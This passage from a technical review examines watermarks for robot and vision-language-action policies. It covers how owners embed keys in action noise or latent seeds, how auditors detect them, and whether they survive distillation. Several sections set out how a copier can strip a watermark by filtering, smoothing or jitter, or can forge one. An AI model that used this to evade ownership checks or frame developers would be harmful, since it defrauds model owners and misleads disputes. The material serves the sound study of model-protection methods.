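They call filtering "the more practical attack", a clear retreat from the original claim that filtering defeats its own purpose. When both changed the commands by the same amount, the mild filter removed far more of the message than noise did. But it also harmed the task more, so someone copying the policy might still prefer noise on a slow vehicle like this one.

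An ownership test might still catch a copier who used the mild filter, because 22.5% is above chance and checking for one known signal over several minutes is easier than decoding one of eight messages in 12 seconds. With the stronger filters, decoding fell to chance, so a longer recording might not have helped. The same filters would presumably harm task performance less if the watermark were in a band that the policy hardly used. Overall, the evidence favours Liu and colleagues' criticism. A copier who can locate the band can probably remove most of the watermark with a loss of performance that many would accept.

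Amir and colleagues also argued that a copier without the key cannot cancel the watermark by jamming, because an independent jamming signal can only add power. This is true of a signal generated from a different seed, which is what they tested. But coloured noise is partly predictable from its own past, so a jammer that reacts to previous actions isn't independent. In the simple filter described earlier, subtracting half of the previous noise value from each new one reduces the variance by 25%. Chang and colleagues now say that a learned jammer might exploit this predictability without the key, although nobody has built one for CoNoCo.

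### Policies without random noise

Many robots use deterministic policies, which always give the same action for the same observation. These have no noise for CoNoCo to replace, so the owner has to add some. Chang and colleagues did this with several simple controllers and compared each one without noise, with white noise, and with a message in coloured noise. In Discovery and the spacecraft-landing task, they found no detectable effect on performance. In the football game, white noise lowered the scoring rate from 1.00 to 0.88, while the version with the message scored 0.90. The noise lowered scoring by making the players less precise, and shaping it into a watermark caused no further loss.

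The same approach could work on flow-matching policies such as π0.5. Random noise reaches the actions in these policies only through the network, but an owner could add a little coloured noise to the finished actions, though this would make them less precise. Liu and colleagues' watermark avoids this loss of precision by marking the latent seed instead.

An owner could also use the messages to identify which customer a robot's policy came from. In a test with four RoboMaster robots, each robot sent one of four symbols, and motion capture recovered all four robots' symbols after ten seconds in each of 20 runs. At that rate, one robot would need about 40 seconds to send eight bits, enough to distinguish 256 customers, though errors become more likely as the message gets longer. Unlike with GuardVLA, the owner only has to change the key for each customer.

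The noise on these robots had a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, a fifth of their base speed of 0.5 metres per second. A watermark this strong might be acceptable on a slow wheeled robot but not on a surgical arm.

In an ownership dispute, a dishonest owner could also film their own marked robot and present the video as evidence against a competitor, because a recording passes the test no matter how old it is. Chang and colleagues suggest deriving the noise from both the key and the time, which would tie a recording to the moment the robot moved.

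### What a test on road vehicles would require

Amir and colleagues imagine regulators checking autonomous vehicles from the outside against a database of certified policies. None of their experiments used a road vehicle, and cars would be much harder to test than small robots on a laboratory floor.

The watermark has to produce a movement that a camera can measure. Suppose it makes a car accelerate from side to side by up to 0.1 metres per second squared. For a steady oscillation at frequency f, the sideways displacement is the acceleration divided by (2πf)². At 1 Hz, that is 2.5 millimetres. If an overhead camera covers 50 metres of road with 1,920 pixels, each pixel covers 2.6 centimetres, so the car would move by about a tenth of a pixel. At 0.2 Hz, it would move 6.3 centimetres, or more than two pixels, but each cycle would take five seconds.

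A car travelling at 10 metres per second crosses the camera's view in five seconds, so the camera would record only one of these slow cycles. If the policy makes ten decisions per second, collecting the 1,000 steps that worked in the experiments would take 100 seconds, during which the car would travel a kilometre. An auditor would need a series of synchronised cameras or a vehicle that followed the car. With a following vehicle, the software would also have to subtract that vehicle's movement.

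A car's response to steering also depends on its speed. On the same curve, doubling the speed quadruples the sideways acceleration, so a car that slows down for a junction is far from time-invariant. A policy such as Alpamayo 2 Super outputs a path, and the software that follows it may smooth away small variations. A realistic experiment would have to include that software, along with traffic, wind and uneven roads.

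The detector's false-positive rate would have to be extremely low if regulators searched a large database. With 1,000 certified signatures and a false-positive rate of 1% for each, a car not in the database would match about ten of them by chance. To keep the overall chance of a false match to 1%, the rate per signature would have to be about one in 100,000. Testing each recording against several hundred thousand random keys could show whether the detector meets that rate.

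The owner would also have to repeat the car's safety tests with the watermark switched on, especially if the policy had been deterministic before. Those tests should include emergency manoeuvres, when even a small random steering error could matter. Alternatively, the owner could switch the watermark off during emergency manoeuvres, but an auditor would then find less evidence of it in footage of a crash.

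## Watermarks in the random seed of an action generator

Someone who finds the frequency band of a watermark in a robot's movements can filter out much of the watermark. Liu and colleagues therefore put their signal into the latent seed from which a flow-matching or diffusion policy generates an action chunk. The network turns the seed into movement in a complicated way, which should make the signal much harder to find in the robot's commands. The signal is also harder for the owner to read, because an auditor has to work out which seed produced each chunk, using the owner's copy of the network.

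### A resold service

Suppose a robotics company supplies a partner with a sealed package for the partner's own warehouses, and the partner secretly sells the service to others under its own name. The partner can alter the commands but not how the package draws its seeds. If the company becomes suspicious and gets legal authority to test the service, an auditor runs tasks on it and records the observations and the commands the robot executes.

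The method is designed for this situation. Like CoNoCo, it does not protect against someone who steals the weights, because the thief can run the policy with ordinary random seeds.

The auditor sees only some of the policy's output, because large policies reserve output channels for several kinds of robot. LingBot-VA has 30 channels. Each of two arms has seven for the position and orientation of its hand, seven for its joints and one for its gripper (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*). In Liu and colleagues' tests, a single-arm robot used seven of these channels and a two-armed robot used 16. For π0.5, which has 32 channels, the numbers were seven and 14.

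### Mixing a key into the seed

The owner's software marks up to five chunks in each rollout. For each one, it uses the secret key to calculate a reference vector r, which has as many entries as the seed. It then mixes the reference with an ordinary random seed z:

z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βr

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the watermark. If β is 0.6, then √(1 − β²) is 0.8. A seed entry of 0.5 and a reference entry of −1.0 then give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1.0) = −0.2.

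These weights leave the seed's distribution unchanged, whatever the value of β. If the entries of z and r are all independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, each entry of the weighted sum z′ is also Gaussian with mean 0, as with CoNoCo's filtered noise. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights, (1 − β²) + β² = 1. Different entries of z′ are independent because they have no inputs in common. The network is unchanged too, so the actions in the chunk keep their usual distribution, and an outsider without the key has no difference in distribution to detect.

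This argument covers one chunk at a time. If the reference were the same in every chunk, the policy would keep starting from similar noise. Developers of watermarks for image generators have faced the same problem. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) put a secret pattern into an image's starting noise and recovered it by running the generator backwards. *Gaussian Shading* (2024) kept the noise Gaussian and proved that this did not harm the images. But according to *SoK*, a 2024 survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, the proof covers only a single image. Images made with one key all start from the same region of the noise space and are less varied. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) solves this by choosing a fresh pattern of plus and minus signs for each image, and *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) also adds fresh randomness each time.

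Repeated seeds could do more damage in a robot. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm using one fixed seed at a time succeeded in picking up a block in about 5% to nearly 100% of attempts, depending on the seed. A watermark that always produced the same seed for a given customer could make that customer's robots fail much more often than another's.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by calculating each reference from the key, the chunk's number and a nonce (a number that changes with every rollout). The auditor needs the nonce to calculate the same references, so a sealed package would have to expose it or let the auditor set it. A dishonest partner might try to withhold it.

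Sealing the seed also prevents honest customers from improving a policy by choosing a better seed. Patil and colleagues found a fixed seed that worked better than random ones on 46 of 51 tasks. But a customer who can choose the seed can also remove the watermark.

### The reference used in the experiments

All the main experiments use β = 1.0, which removes the ordinary seed from the formula, so z′ equals r. The proof still holds, provided that the entries of r are independent Gaussians.

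The reference in the experiments does not seem to meet that condition. Liu and colleagues describe it as four Gaussian tones at 1–2 Hz. A natural way to build one channel of such a reference is

r(t) = ½ Σ [a cos(2πft) + b sin(2πft)]

The sum covers the four frequencies f, and each tone has its own random strengths, a and b, drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution. Each entry has mean 0 and variance 1, so on its own it looks like ordinary noise. But neighbouring entries are strongly correlated, whereas in ordinary noise they are uncorrelated. At 20 actions per second, a tone of frequency f gives them a correlation of cos(2πf/20), which is between 0.81 and 0.95 for these frequencies. In a chunk of 50 steps, the eight random strengths would determine all 50 entries of a channel. Sun and colleagues trained π0.5 with chunks of only ten steps. At that length, a 1 Hz tone would complete half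 a cycle, and the seed would change slowly from one end of the chunk to the other.

Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that any β preserves the "marginal" Gaussian distribution. This is true of each entry separately, but they mention no step there that removes the correlation between entries. In their security analysis, they describe the reference differently: a hash function (which turns any input into a random-looking number) supplies a Gaussian value for each coordinate. If these coordinates are the entries of the seed, the proof holds but there are no tones. The correlation remains if they are instead the strengths of the tones.

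The claim that marked and ordinary actions are statistically identical is therefore doubtful for the version they tested. The policy learned from uncorrelated noise, so slow tones in its seed might produce slow patterns in its commands. The evaluation does not include a classifier trained to tell marked actions from unmarked ones, which would show whether an outsider could detect such patterns. An owner could satisfy the proof's conditions by generating every entry of r independently. Chang and colleagues are more cautious about their messages in robot motion, claiming to hide the content from outsiders but not the presence of a signal.

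### Recovering the seed

To find the seed behind a recorded chunk, the auditor runs the owner's network on the same observation and searches for a seed that reproduces the commands. The search minimises

‖F(z; o) − y‖² / (2σ²) + (λ/2)‖z‖²

Here y is the recorded commands, and F(z; o) is the network's output in the same channels. The first term measures how badly a candidate seed fits. The second penalises large seeds, which a Gaussian distribution rarely produces. The constants σ and λ balance the two terms. The result is a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable seed given the evidence.

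The penalty matters because many seeds can fit the same commands. Suppose a seed has two entries and the robot's only visible command is their sum, 1.0. The seeds (0.9, 0.1) and (3, −2) both fit, but the penalty favours the smallest seed that fits, (0.5, 0.5). If the true seed was (0.9, 0.1), this estimate is wrong but still points in roughly the right direction, so it provides some evidence about the key. A real network is too complicated to solve this way, so the program starts from several random seeds, improves each one step by step and keeps the best.

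Liu and colleagues compared this search with running the policy backwards, the method *Tree-Ring Watermarks* used for images. They used 50 marked and 50 unmarked rollouts of π0.5. Running the policy backwards requires values for all 32 channels, so the auditor has to fill in the 25 that the robot did not use.

| Channels seen | Method | AUC for one chunk |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | Running backwards | 0.809 |
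| All 32 | Search | 0.994 |
| 7 of 32 | Running backwards, nothing filled in | 0.492 |
| 7 of 32 | Running backwards, correct values filled in | 0.969 |
| 7 of 32 | Running backwards, wrong constant filled in | 0.678 |
| 7 of 32 | Search | 0.775 |

They assume an auditor would not normally know the correct values. But the owner, who trained the policy, should know what its own software put in the unused channels, which was zero in this test. An owner could therefore often get better results by running the policy backwards. The search would still be useful if the partner had altered the commands, because the auditor can include a known alteration in the calculation.

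Some policies are harder to audit. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a flow-matching policy that generates actions in chunks of 50 steps, with 32 numbers per step. The robot executes only seven channels of the first five steps, or 35 of the 1,600 numbers. Liu and colleagues' formula uses those seven channels for all 50 steps, or 350 numbers, so an auditor would have to record the chunk before the robot's software discarded most of it. The policy also adds fresh noise at each of ten generation steps, so the seed alone doesn't determine the action, and an auditor would have to recover all the added noise as well.

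World-action models present a similar difficulty. LingBot-VA draws one noise vector to predict the coming video and another to generate the actions. If only the action noise carries the watermark, the auditor presumably also needs the same predicted video to detect it. The owner could let the auditor reproduce that video by deriving the video noise from the key too.

### Scoring a key

The auditor uses the owner's key to calculate the references and compares them with the recovered seeds by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. If the reference is (1.2, −0.5, 0.3) and the recovered seed is (0.9, −0.2, −0.1), the score is 1.08 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 1.15. A wrong key produces an unrelated reference, so the positive and negative products tend to cancel.

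Scores also depend on the task and the length of the rollout. To correct for this, the auditor scores the same rollout with 32 random decoy keys, subtracts the average decoy score from the owner's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the decoy scores. If the owner's key scores 31 and the decoys average 3 with a standard deviation of 10, the calibrated score is 2.8. Without the watermark, calibrated scores should average about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.

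The auditor then adds up the calibrated scores from several rollouts. Over 16 rollouts without the watermark, the total should have a standard deviation of √16 = 4, so a threshold of about 9.3 would give a false-positive rate of 1%. Liu and colleagues set the threshold from the decoys' totals instead of using this approximation.

### How many rollouts an audit needs

On the single-arm tasks, one rollout of π0.5 gave an AUC of 0.901. If the scores of marked and unmarked rollouts are both Gaussian with the same spread, the AUC determines d′, the distance between their averages in standard deviations.

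The difference between a marked rollout's score and an unmarked one's has mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below x. Since Φ(1.287) = 0.901, d′ is 1.287 × √2 = 1.82.

Adding n independent rollouts multiplies the distance between the averages by n but the standard deviation by only √n. The totals are therefore √n × d′ standard deviations apart. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the unmarked average, so the detection rate is

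Φ(1.82√n − 2.33)

| Rollouts | Expected detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 6 | 98.3% |
| 7 | 99.4% |

Detecting at least 99% of marked policies requires 1.82√n to be at least 4.65, so n must be at least 6.5, which rounds up to seven rollouts. Marked rollouts averaged 266 steps on these tasks, so seven would take about a minute and a half of robot movement at 20 actions per second, plus the time to reset the scene.

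Liu and colleagues compared their version of this formula with measured detection rates in 168 combinations of policy, attack and number of rollouts. The two agreed in 165, either within the statistical uncertainty or to within five percentage points. The agreement shows that totals soon become roughly Gaussian. It is weaker evidence that real rollouts are independent, because the researchers formed their groups by drawing repeatedly from one pool of recordings, which makes the draws independent by construction. Rollouts in an audit may not be independent, since the same miscalibrated camera could affect all of them.

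### Detection and identification of customers

The main tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated single-arm tasks, and RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. The table compares rollouts with and without the watermark. The last two columns show how often the right key scored highest of 33 keys. Guessing would succeed 3% of the time.

| Policy and tasks | Task success without watermark | Task success with watermark | AUC, one rollout | Right key named, one rollout | Right key named, 16 rollouts |
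|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-10 | 94% | 96% | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin | 57% | 53% | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 96% | 96% | 0.901 | 44% | 100% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 50% | 57% | 0.852 | 23% | 100% |

The auditor detected every marked policy in all four combinations, using 16 rollouts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The watermark had no clear effect on task success. If there were 100 rollouts of each kind, chance alone would often produce differences of four to seven percentage points in success rate.

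The RoboTwin tests are a less convincing check on performance. Li and colleagues report success rates of about 92% for LingBot-VA and 77–83% for π0.5 across 50 RoboTwin tasks, far above those of the unmarked policies in the watermark tests. The watermark test of π0.5 also used only one RoboTwin task. Testing a policy that fails half the time may not show whether the watermark would interfere with precise, reliable work.

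An owner who gives each customer a different key can use the same recordings to find out whose service a partner is reselling. As with CoNoCo, this needs no retraining. The suspect policy might not carry any of the owner's keys, so always naming the customer whose key scores highest would sometimes accuse the wrong one. Liu and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, which names a customer only when the highest score passes a threshold that unmarked policies exceed 1% of the time. With 16 rollouts, it identified the right key at least 99% of the time in every combination.

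*Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (2026) encodes a message in a policy's random choices while preserving the distribution of its actions. If the message is a customer's number, an auditor could read it directly instead of trying every key. The paper describes policy watermarks with longer messages as largely unexplored.

### Smoothing, jitter and delay

A partner who cannot open the package can still alter the commands it outputs. Liu and colleagues tested clipping, smoothing (averaging each command with earlier ones), jitter (adding random noise) and delay. None of these hid the watermark in LingBot-VA. The watermark in π0.5 also remained detectable on RoboTwin, although delay reduced the detection rate with 16 rollouts to about 84%.

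The watermark in π0.5 was much easier to hide on LIBERO-10, where the auditor saw only seven channels.

| Change to the commands | AUC, one rollout | Detected with 16 rollouts | Detected with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Default smoothing | 0.70 | 69% | 100% |
| Strongest smoothing | 0.54 | 2% | 9% |
| Default jitter | 0.73 | 85% | 100% |
| Strongest jitter | 0.56 | 5% | 17% |

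The robot still succeeded at about 95% of its tasks with the strongest smoothing or jitter. A partner could therefore hide the watermark with a few lines of code and deliver almost the same service. The auditor could collect more rollouts, but they would need about 1,000 for the strongest smoothing and 500 for the strongest jitter, by the formula above. The search for the seed relies on very small differences between commands, which probably explains why mild processing can weaken detection so much.

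Liu and colleagues did not test the seed watermark against the band-stop filter that had removed most of their sine waves from the robot's commands. This test would be important if the seed contains tones in the same 1–2 Hz band. They argue that the network spreads the signal out so that no single band contains it, but smoothing succeeded on π0.5, so the filter is worth testing.

A delay shifts the commands in time, so the auditor can look for the shift that gives the best match. For a one-step delay on LIBERO-10, this raised the detection rate for π0.5 from 28% to 100% with 16 rollouts. For a two-step delay with 16 rollouts, the paper gives 96% in one table and 41% in another, though both tables give 100% with 64 rollouts.

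Searching for the best shift also makes false alarms more likely. The program chooses the shift that maximises the owner's score, then scores the decoy keys at that same shift, so only the owner's key gets several attempts. With five independent attempts, a false-positive rate of 1% would rise to almost 5%. The real increase should be smaller if the reference changes slowly, because neighbouring shifts then give similar scores. Finding the best shift separately for each decoy key would remove the owner's advantage.

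### Fine-tuned and compressed versions

An owner may supply a modified version of its policy but audit that version with the original network. Liu and colleagues tested this with LoRA fine-tuning, 8-bit quantisation and pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. With 16 rollouts, the auditor detected every fine-tuned version.

Compression caused problems only for π0.5 on RoboTwin, where the auditor detected 56% of marked policies after pruning and 94% after quantisation. With 64 rollouts, it detected all of them. Naming the customer was harder, and after pruning the strict rule succeeded only 3% of the time with 16 rollouts and 44% with 64. These tests compressed only the part of π0.5 that generates actions, about 16% of its weights. Compressing the whole model reduced its task success to 41%.

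On LIBERO-10, the modified versions of π0.5 were easier to detect than the original, with AUCs of 0.99–1.00 for one rollout compared with 0.90. Changing the network should normally make its seeds harder to recover using the original network, so the tests may have differed in other ways, and the figures do not reliably measure how much each change weakens the watermark.

### Removal by someone with the weights

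Liu and colleagues also gave an attacker the policy's weights and the complete detector. The attacker fine-tuned the policy to lower the owner's score while keeping its actions close to the original policy's. Varying the importance of the second goal showed how much performance the attacker had to give up to lower the score.

The attack did not hide the watermark in π0.5. On LIBERO-10, the detection rate with 16 rollouts stayed above 99.99%, even when the attack reduced the robot's task success to zero. For LingBot-VA on the same tasks, the attack made customers harder to identify only when it reduced task success to 44% or less.

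The attack worked better against LingBot-VA on RoboTwin. It reduced correct identification under the strict rule from 99.9% to 57%, while task success fell from 82% to 66%. The AUC for detecting the watermark remained 0.999. An owner could still show that the service used its policy, but often could not identify which customer had supplied it.

These results provide little evidence about theft of the weights, because the attacker had to keep using the owner's source of seeds, which a real thief would replace. Someone who trains a new policy on the service's outputs also avoids the watermark, as described in the section on distillation.

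### False matches

Liu and colleagues checked their thresholds on rollouts of the same policies without a watermark. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and met it in three of the four combinations. For LingBot-VA on RoboTwin, the rate was 2.0% with one rollout and 2.4% with 16. Patterns in this policy's recovered seeds weakly resembled the owner's reference even without the watermark.

More rollouts can make such an error worse. Suppose an innocent policy scores only 0.05 standard deviations above the decoys on average. The false-positive rate then rises from 1% to about 1.7% over 16 rollouts, and to about 23% over the 1,000 rollouts that might be needed to overcome strong smoothing.

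A separate analysis tested whether a wrong key could match a marked policy, using 1,024 random keys on 300 marked rollouts of π0.5, in groups of 16. A threshold of 11.8 let through about one wrong key in 1,000, while the true key averaged 38.6. If the wrong keys' totals follow a Gaussian distribution, a threshold of 18.3 would let through one in a million, and 23.1 one in a billion. The true key would still pass these higher thresholds almost every time.

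The last two rates are extrapolations, because 1,024 keys are enough to measure a rate of about one in 1,000 but not one in a billion. Real scores might have more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution predicts. The threshold also has to suit the number of keys. An owner with 1,000 customers should expect about one accidental match at a threshold of 11.8.

Guessing the owner's exact 128-bit key is practically impossible, but a forger needs only some key that passes the test, which takes about 1,000 guesses at a threshold of 11.8. Each guess takes little computation because the forger has to recover the seeds, the slow part, only once. The hash function does prevent a forger from improving a guess gradually, since similar keys produce unrelated references. In one attempt to do so, the forger found a key that matched a single rollout, but its total over a group was −1.3.

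A cryptographic guarantee would show that forging a match is as hard as solving a problem experts believe is infeasible. Liu and colleagues instead measured how often random guesses succeed on one policy and one set of tasks, and they warn against relying too heavily on the method in court. As with trigger images, the owner also has to commit to the key beforehand. *SoK* suggests the same safeguard for AI-generated images.

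An auditor could then avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing the owner's key with many random ones, as with CoNoCo. If the suspect has never used the owner's key, the chance that it scores higher than all 999 freshly drawn random keys is one in 1,000, provided that the auditor treats every key the same way. This is an average over all the keys an owner might have chosen, so an unlucky key could still match a particular innocent policy more often. An auditor could check for this by testing the owner's key on other developers' policies, which Liu and colleagues have not yet done.

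## Whether a watermark survives distillation

Someone who distils a policy trains a new network on its actions, then runs it with their own random noise. The copy contains none of the owner's trained weights and never uses the owner's key. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), which concerns watermarks for classifiers and similar models, points out that a distilled copy can inherit a watermark only through the outputs it imitates. A policy's outputs are actions, so to survive distillation its watermark has to be a regular pattern in those actions that the copy can learn. A watermark survives fine-tuning, compression and filtering more easily because they leave some of the owner's network or noise in place.

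### Tests on policies

| Study | Watermark | How the researchers made the copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Secret environment | Imitation of normal CartPole runs | The copies lacked the watermark |
| Sun and colleagues | GuardVLA | Brief further training of the marked policy | 100% confidence |
| Amir and colleagues | CoNoCo | No experiment | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Hidden signal in the seed | Training on the marked policy's actions | AUC 0.504 and 0.508 |
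| Liu and colleagues | Small table of repeated seed biases | Training on the marked policy's actions | AUC 0.74–0.87 |

Chen and colleagues marked CartPole policies with Behzadan and Hsu's secret environment. They trained three marked policies with each of three algorithms and then copied them by imitation. The copies scored as well as the originals on the normal task but behaved quite differently from them in the secret environment. This is to be expected, because the copier had recorded only normal runs, which contain none of the secret states. The safe-state watermark from 2021 might do better, because it changes how often a policy chooses each action in ordinary states.

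GuardVLA's perfect score comes from a much easier test. Sun and colleagues report in their appendix that the student started from the protected policy's weights, so it already had the watermark before training. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same policy. The student then trained with LoRA for only 400 steps of eight examples each, whereas watermarking the policy had taken 150,000 steps.

The training objective was weighted 90% towards matching the teacher's outputs and 10% towards the task itself. The two networks started out identical, so at first there was almost no mismatch to correct. The main text also mentions copying the teacher's intermediate representations, but the objective in the appendix does not include them. Either way, the experiment resembles a short round of fine-tuning more than theft through an API.

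A new student would probably not inherit GuardVLA's watermark, because it would learn from ordinary images and the marked policy's actions are almost the same as an unmarked policy's. Sun and colleagues could run a fairer test by training the public OpenVLA model on the marked policy's actions and then applying the detector.

Amir and colleagues concede that distillation may remove CoNoCo's watermark. This seems likely, because a student that outputs one action per observation learns roughly the average action, and CoNoCo's noise averages to zero. A student that outputs long action chunks might learn to vary its movements at the same rate as the noise, but it would still not reproduce the secret sequence that the detector looks for. The owner could instead check for extra movement in the secret frequency band, but a policy that wasn't copied might naturally move at that rate too.

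In the most informative experiment, Liu and colleagues took the images from a set of robot demonstrations and replaced the recorded actions with those of a marked π0.5. They then trained a student on this data for 1,500 steps and ran it with ordinary noise. The detector could not distinguish this student from one trained without the watermark, and the result for LingBot-VA was the same. The π0.5 student was a LoRA version of an existing network, so it probably had much in common with its teacher. If the watermark disappeared even in this student, it is unlikely to survive in a completely new network.

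They also tried a watermark that a student could learn more easily, which used a table of 20, 80 or 160 bias vectors. Before each action chunk, the owner's software rounds the robot's current state to coarse values and hashes the result to choose a vector from the table, which it adds to the random seed. The same situation therefore always gets the same bias, which shifts the robot's movements consistently, and the student learns the shift along with the task.

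By the Gaussian formula used for the hidden watermark, testing one rollout would detect only 8% of marked students at a false-positive rate of 1% if the AUC is 0.74, and 23% if it is 0.87. To detect 99% of them at the same false-positive rate, an auditor would need about 27 rollouts at the lower AUC and about nine at the higher, which is quite practical.

These estimates may be optimistic because the AUC compares a marked student with a clean one, and two students can differ for reasons unrelated to the watermark. The comparison with decoy keys removes some of these differences, but an owner would need to test many clean students before relying on the method in court.

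### Is the conflict with secrecy a theorem?

Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a watermark can be well hidden or easy to inherit, but not both. Part of this follows from a simple argument. Let p(a|o) be the probability that the unmarked policy chooses action a after observation o, and let q(a|o) be the same probability for the marked policy with the owner's actual key. If

q(a|o) = p(a|o)

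for every action and observation, then a student that learns q perfectly has also learned p. It is identical to a perfect student of the unmarked policy, so no test can tell the two apart.

The hidden seed watermark is meant to satisfy this equation. Its reference vector changes with every rollout and chunk, so the same observation has a different reference each time. The student receives the observation but cannot calculate the reference, and the references average out over many examples. The slow tones in the tested references might still have left a general pattern for students to learn, but the detector checks only for specific references and found none.

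The argument does not fully apply to real students, because they learn from limited data and may memorise some of it. A student that trained many times on the same few recordings might reproduce individual marked chunks. An owner that had logged its API's answers could then show the student the same images and look for those chunks. Liu and colleagues' experiment makes this seem unlikely for a normally trained student, but no theorem rules it out.

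The equation also allows a student to inherit a watermark that the copier can't see. A perfect student can inherit a mark only if q differs from p, but the copier usually has only q. Suppose a driving policy meets a parked van in 1,000 distinguishable situations and would normally wait half the time in each. The owner's key raises this to 60% in some situations and lowers it to 40% in the others. A student with enough examples learns these frequencies.

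The owner then puts the student in each situation once and counts how often it makes the choice that the key favours. A marked student should do so about 600 times and an unmarked one about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the difference is clear. A copier who knew that the normal rate was always 50% could also discover the watermark by collecting many answers for each situation. But a real policy's rates vary between scenes, and without the unmarked policy the copier may not know which differences are natural.

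Inheritance therefore strictly conflicts only with perfect secrecy from someone who has the unmarked policy for comparison. Against an ordinary API customer, an owner may be able to have a fair amount of both, but would have to keep the unmarked version private from every customer.

### Radioactive watermarks in images and text

Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it passes into models trained on marked outputs. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) defines a watermark as radioactive if a detector can still find it in the images of a second model trained on the first model's marked images. The definition assumes that the auditor no longer has the training images.

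The image watermark in *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) combines random noise with a secret pattern, as the hidden robot watermark does, but it uses the same pattern for every image. With weights of 0.8 for the random noise and 0.6 for the pattern, a pattern entry of −1.0 gives that entry of the mixed noise an average of −0.6 and a variance of 0.64. The robot watermark avoids this shift in the average by changing its pattern every time.

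SERUM reports that its watermark remains detectable in the outputs of other models trained or fine-tuned on marked images. This supports the idea that whether a student model can inherit a watermark depends on repetition of the signal, not on where the owner puts it.

Kociszewski and colleagues give each user a different combination of repeated patterns, so an owner isn't necessarily limited to a few customers. Taking 20 patterns three at a time provides 1,140 combinations. But each pattern then receives only a third of the watermark's power, so each might be harder for a student to learn.

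A radioactive watermark can also carry a message, but a long message is harder to pass on. In *HMARK*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) shifted an image generator's internal representation of high-level features by the same amount in every image with the same message. The shift might make a face look slightly older. They fine-tuned another generator on 10,000 marked faces, and their detector recognised its images with an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.532 for an older watermark called Recipe. Both had been about 99% accurate on the marked training images.

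With an 8-bit message, the detector recovered 95% of the bits from the new generator's images. With 32 bits, it recovered only 69%, compared with 50% from guessing. The perfect AUC also came from a comparison with a generator that had not been fine-tuned. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the same faces without the watermark, the detector wrongly flagged 6% of its images. Anyone accusing a company of distillation needs this stricter comparison, because the company will usually have trained its model on similar data.

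The student's training method matters too. *BitMark* (2025) found its watermark in nearly all the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 after fine-tuning on marked images from a different kind of generator. It also reports an explanation for why earlier diffusion-model watermarks did not transfer. The student compresses each image and adds noise to it during training, which can destroy a faint signal before the student learns it.

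Text watermarks can also survive distillation. In *MarkTune* (2025), a student language model inherited much of its teacher's watermark after 5,000 training steps. The student had the same design and size as the teacher and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which reveal far more than a finished answer. A robot API that returns only actions doesn't provide these probabilities. Many robot companies would want a smaller student, a case that *MarkTune* leaves as an open problem.

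### What would have to change for robot actions

A radioactive watermark for a robot policy has to change something the student is trained to match, such as the average movement in a given situation or the frequency of each choice. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* uses this principle for classifiers, where the student matches probabilities or internal features. Watermarking continuous actions is harder because the watermark has to be small compared with the movements' natural variation.

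Suppose the key moves a gripper's path one millimetre to the left in one situation, and the path normally varies with a standard deviation of ten millimetres. An average over 400 independent examples has a standard error of 10/√400 = 0.5 millimetres, so the student has just enough data to learn the shift. The VLA-AD experiments used about 81,000 camera frames for ten tasks. Dividing them among 160 situations gives about 500 frames each, but successive frames are very similar, so they provide much less information than 500 independent examples. With 20 situations, each would have about 4,000 frames. An owner therefore has to use a few shifts and repeat them often, or make the shifts larger.

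Averaging repeated answers reduces random noise but not a consistent shift. Diluting the data works better for the copier. For example, mixing the marked actions with an equal number of human demonstrations might halve the learned shift, and the auditor would then need about four times as many rollouts to detect it.

The same consistency makes the watermark riskier for the owner's customers. Random errors partly cancel over many movements, but a policy that always aims a plug one millimetre to the left may fail every time. The owner would have to confine the shifts to movements where precision doesn't matter, such as the path of an empty gripper across a table. A copier who kept only successful runs, as in VLA-AD, would also discard many of the runs that failed because of the watermark.

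A watermark may be more likely to survive in choices between equally good actions. The key could determine which of two identical cups a robot picks up first, or which way it goes round an obstacle. A student with a different network, or even a different robot arm, could still learn these preferences, and smoothing the motor commands would not remove them. HMARK similarly uses high-level features instead of individual pixels. A narrow job such as packing boxes might involve few suitable choices, and the owner would have to show that other policies don't have the same preferences.

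*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out conditions that an experiment on robots could adopt. The test should detect nearly all students of the marked model and wrongly flag very few students of the unmarked one. The watermark should have little effect on the performance of either the teacher or the student. Researchers working on robots would also have to check that it has little effect on the teacher's safety. They should train students from scratch with different network designs, since the published tests on large policies used students that started from existing weights.

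Even a reliable radioactive watermark would not show who did the copying. A company might buy robot recordings from a supplier without knowing that another firm's policy had produced the actions, and its own policy would then inherit the watermark. An attacker could also forge the watermark. In *DITTO* (2025), a student language model learns a watermark from its teacher's text, and an attacker extracts the signal to forge it. Someone who did this with a robot policy could publish marked recordings so that developers who trained on them would look like thieves. The owner would still need evidence such as API logs or purchase records to connect the accused company to the copying.

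## Fingerprints, membership tests and protected training data

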